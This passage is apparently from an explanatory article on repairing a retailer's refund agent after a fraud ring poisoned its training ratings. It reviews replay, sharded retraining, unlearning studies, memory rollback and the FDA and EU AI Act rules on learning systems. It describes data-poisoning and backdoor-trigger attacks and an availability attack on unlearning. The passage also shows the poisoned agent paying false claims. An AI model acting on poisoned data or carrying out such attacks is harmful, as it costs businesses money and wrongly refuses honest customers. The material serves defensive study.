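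It could instead restore the snapshot and replay the 12 weeks of training without the ring's 360 ratings. Stoica and colleagues proposed combining replay with incremental computation, which recalculates only what a change affects. Replay keeps what the agent learned from honest data, but it can't recover evidence the agent never collected. If the poisoned agent stopped asking couriers for proof of delivery, the replayed data won't include the answers they would have given.

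Replay also requires the retailer to identify nearly all the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports experiments in which an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data. Retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm, because the other 20% caused it again. If the retailer identified 80% of the ring's accounts (24 of 30), 72 false ratings would stay in the data. An attack on ratings may need more or fewer examples, but the retailer shouldn't assume that removing most of the false ratings removes most of the effect.

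Engineers can also prepare for data removal when they first train the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. To remove an example, engineers retrain only the model that learned from it. How much retraining this avoids depends on how widely the bad data is spread. If the retailer assigned accounts at random to 20 parts, the ring's 30 accounts would fall into about 16 of them, so the retailer would have to retrain about 16 of the 20 models. Grouping accounts by delivery area might put the ring in two or three parts, though it would then have more influence over those models. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, so it may handle unusual claims badly.

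### Unlearning without starting again

Retraining a large model can be too expensive, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never learned from certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such methods under generous conditions, giving each one the exact set of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training.

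One attack was meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy. With 1,250 of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the classifier's accuracy was 70%. Retraining without the poisoned images raised it to 89%. The table shows the accuracy after unlearning.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Continue training on clean data | 87% |
| SCRUB, which trains a new model partly to imitate the old one | 84% |
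| Continue training only the last layers | 64% |
| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 43% |
| Three others, including reversing the training on the poison | 10% |

With ten image categories, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. Continuing to train on clean data did nearly as well as retraining here, but it typically failed against attacks that targeted particular images, even though the model's general accuracy stayed high. Reversing the training on the poisoned data reduced the effect of a targeted attack on the image classifier, but not on GPT-2, a small language model. None of the methods matched retraining across all the attacks.

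Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common test of unlearning gives false reassurance. It checks whether the model's error on a deleted example is as low as on examples it learned from, and most of the methods did well on it. The researchers therefore added faint random noise ξ to some training images, ran the unlearning methods on those images, and calculated

⟨g, ξ⟩/(s‖g‖),

where s is the size of the noise and g is the direction of change to the original image that would raise the model's error fastest. This averages about zero if the model never saw the noise. After unlearning, the average often remained higher, which showed that the images still had an effect. An operator could use the same idea to test an unlearning method by marking some harmless examples before training and then trying to remove them.

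The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. Poisoned examples seem to move a model further than ordinary ones do, so undoing their effect takes more training. They also seem to move it in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data doesn't bring it back. Experiments on simple linear models supported both explanations. Both are less certain for large neural networks, and the language model in the study had only 355 million parameters.

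Other studies found that unlearning often leaves some of the damage. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reports that unlearning reduced the effect of swapped labels, but no method it tested removed the effect completely. *MUBox* (2025) tested methods against both swapped labels and hidden triggers, again assuming that the operator had found all the poison. Success varied significantly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, did not preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned examples rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

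*Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that SSD, an unlearning method that weakens the parts of a network most closely associated with the unwanted data, removed one kind of image trigger when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning can therefore sometimes do better than replay when much of the poison is still unidentified, because it can weaken the trigger itself. But the retailer would have to know which kind of attack it faced.

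Attackers can also slow down unlearning if the method's running time depends on the data. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who supply data designed to do this and then ask the operator to delete it. For the refund agent, this would be an attack on availability, since the retailer might have to stop the agent's learning while processing the deletions.

### What a restored model leaves behind

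Restoring even a perfect copy of the week 8 model wouldn't return the whole system to week 8. The agent's memory may contain notes from the 12 weeks of the attack, such as a record that paying perfume claims without proof of delivery works well. The restored model would retrieve that note and follow it. The ring's ratings would also still be in the training data, and the next weekly update would use them. A snapshot therefore has to include memories, skills and working rules as well as weights, and the retailer has to block the bad source before learning resumes.

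Restoring the old memory can also delete records that the retailer still needs. If the agent promised a customer in week 15 that a replacement kettle would arrive by Friday, the restored agent would have no record of it. The retailer should keep promises and payments in the ledger, where a rollback of the agent can't delete them, and roll back only what the agent learned from them.

Changing the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. If it paid 30 false perfume claims a week at £50 each for 12 weeks, the ring has £18,000, and the retailer may never get it back. Honest customers may also have been wrongly refused. Stoica and colleagues suggested using replay to redo decisions after removing fraudulent data. The retailer could run the repaired agent on the 12,000 claims from those weeks and ask staff to review every claim where its decision differed. This would find many customers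 who deserved a refund, but it couldn't show how a customer would have replied to a question that the poisoned agent never asked. The retailer can also limit the problem by delaying large payments for a few days, so that it can cancel them if it discovers an attack.

### Rules for systems that change

Regulators also have to choose between speed and checking. If every change to a medical device required a new review, manufacturers would have good reason to leave a flawed model in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes, which it reviews with the device. They can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test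 and introduce them, and what effects they may have.

The FDA published a draft of this guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. According to the legal news site National Law Review, the plans can cover changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, and changes that need human action. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reports that manufacturers should say which kind they intend, and whether devices will all change in the same way or adapt to a particular clinic or patient. The changes must also be specific enough to test.

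That last requirement suits some kinds of learning better than others. A similar plan for the refund agent could allow weekly changes to how often it asks for photographs, if audited accuracy passed the Hoeffding test. Such a plan would be much harder to write for an agent that creates its own skills, because nobody can specify the tests for a skill that doesn't exist yet.

The EU's AI Act (2024) also allows planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the original assessment itself, so the strictness of the exemption depends on the provider's own tests.

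The Act also addresses two problems of continuous learning. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs become inputs to its later operation, which the Act calls feedback loops. They must also take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The Act doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand, so providers must decide how much protection is adequate.

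These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An agent that only settles refunds would probably not count as high-risk. If the retailer also used it to judge which customers could safely buy on credit, the rules would probably apply to it from 2 December 2027.
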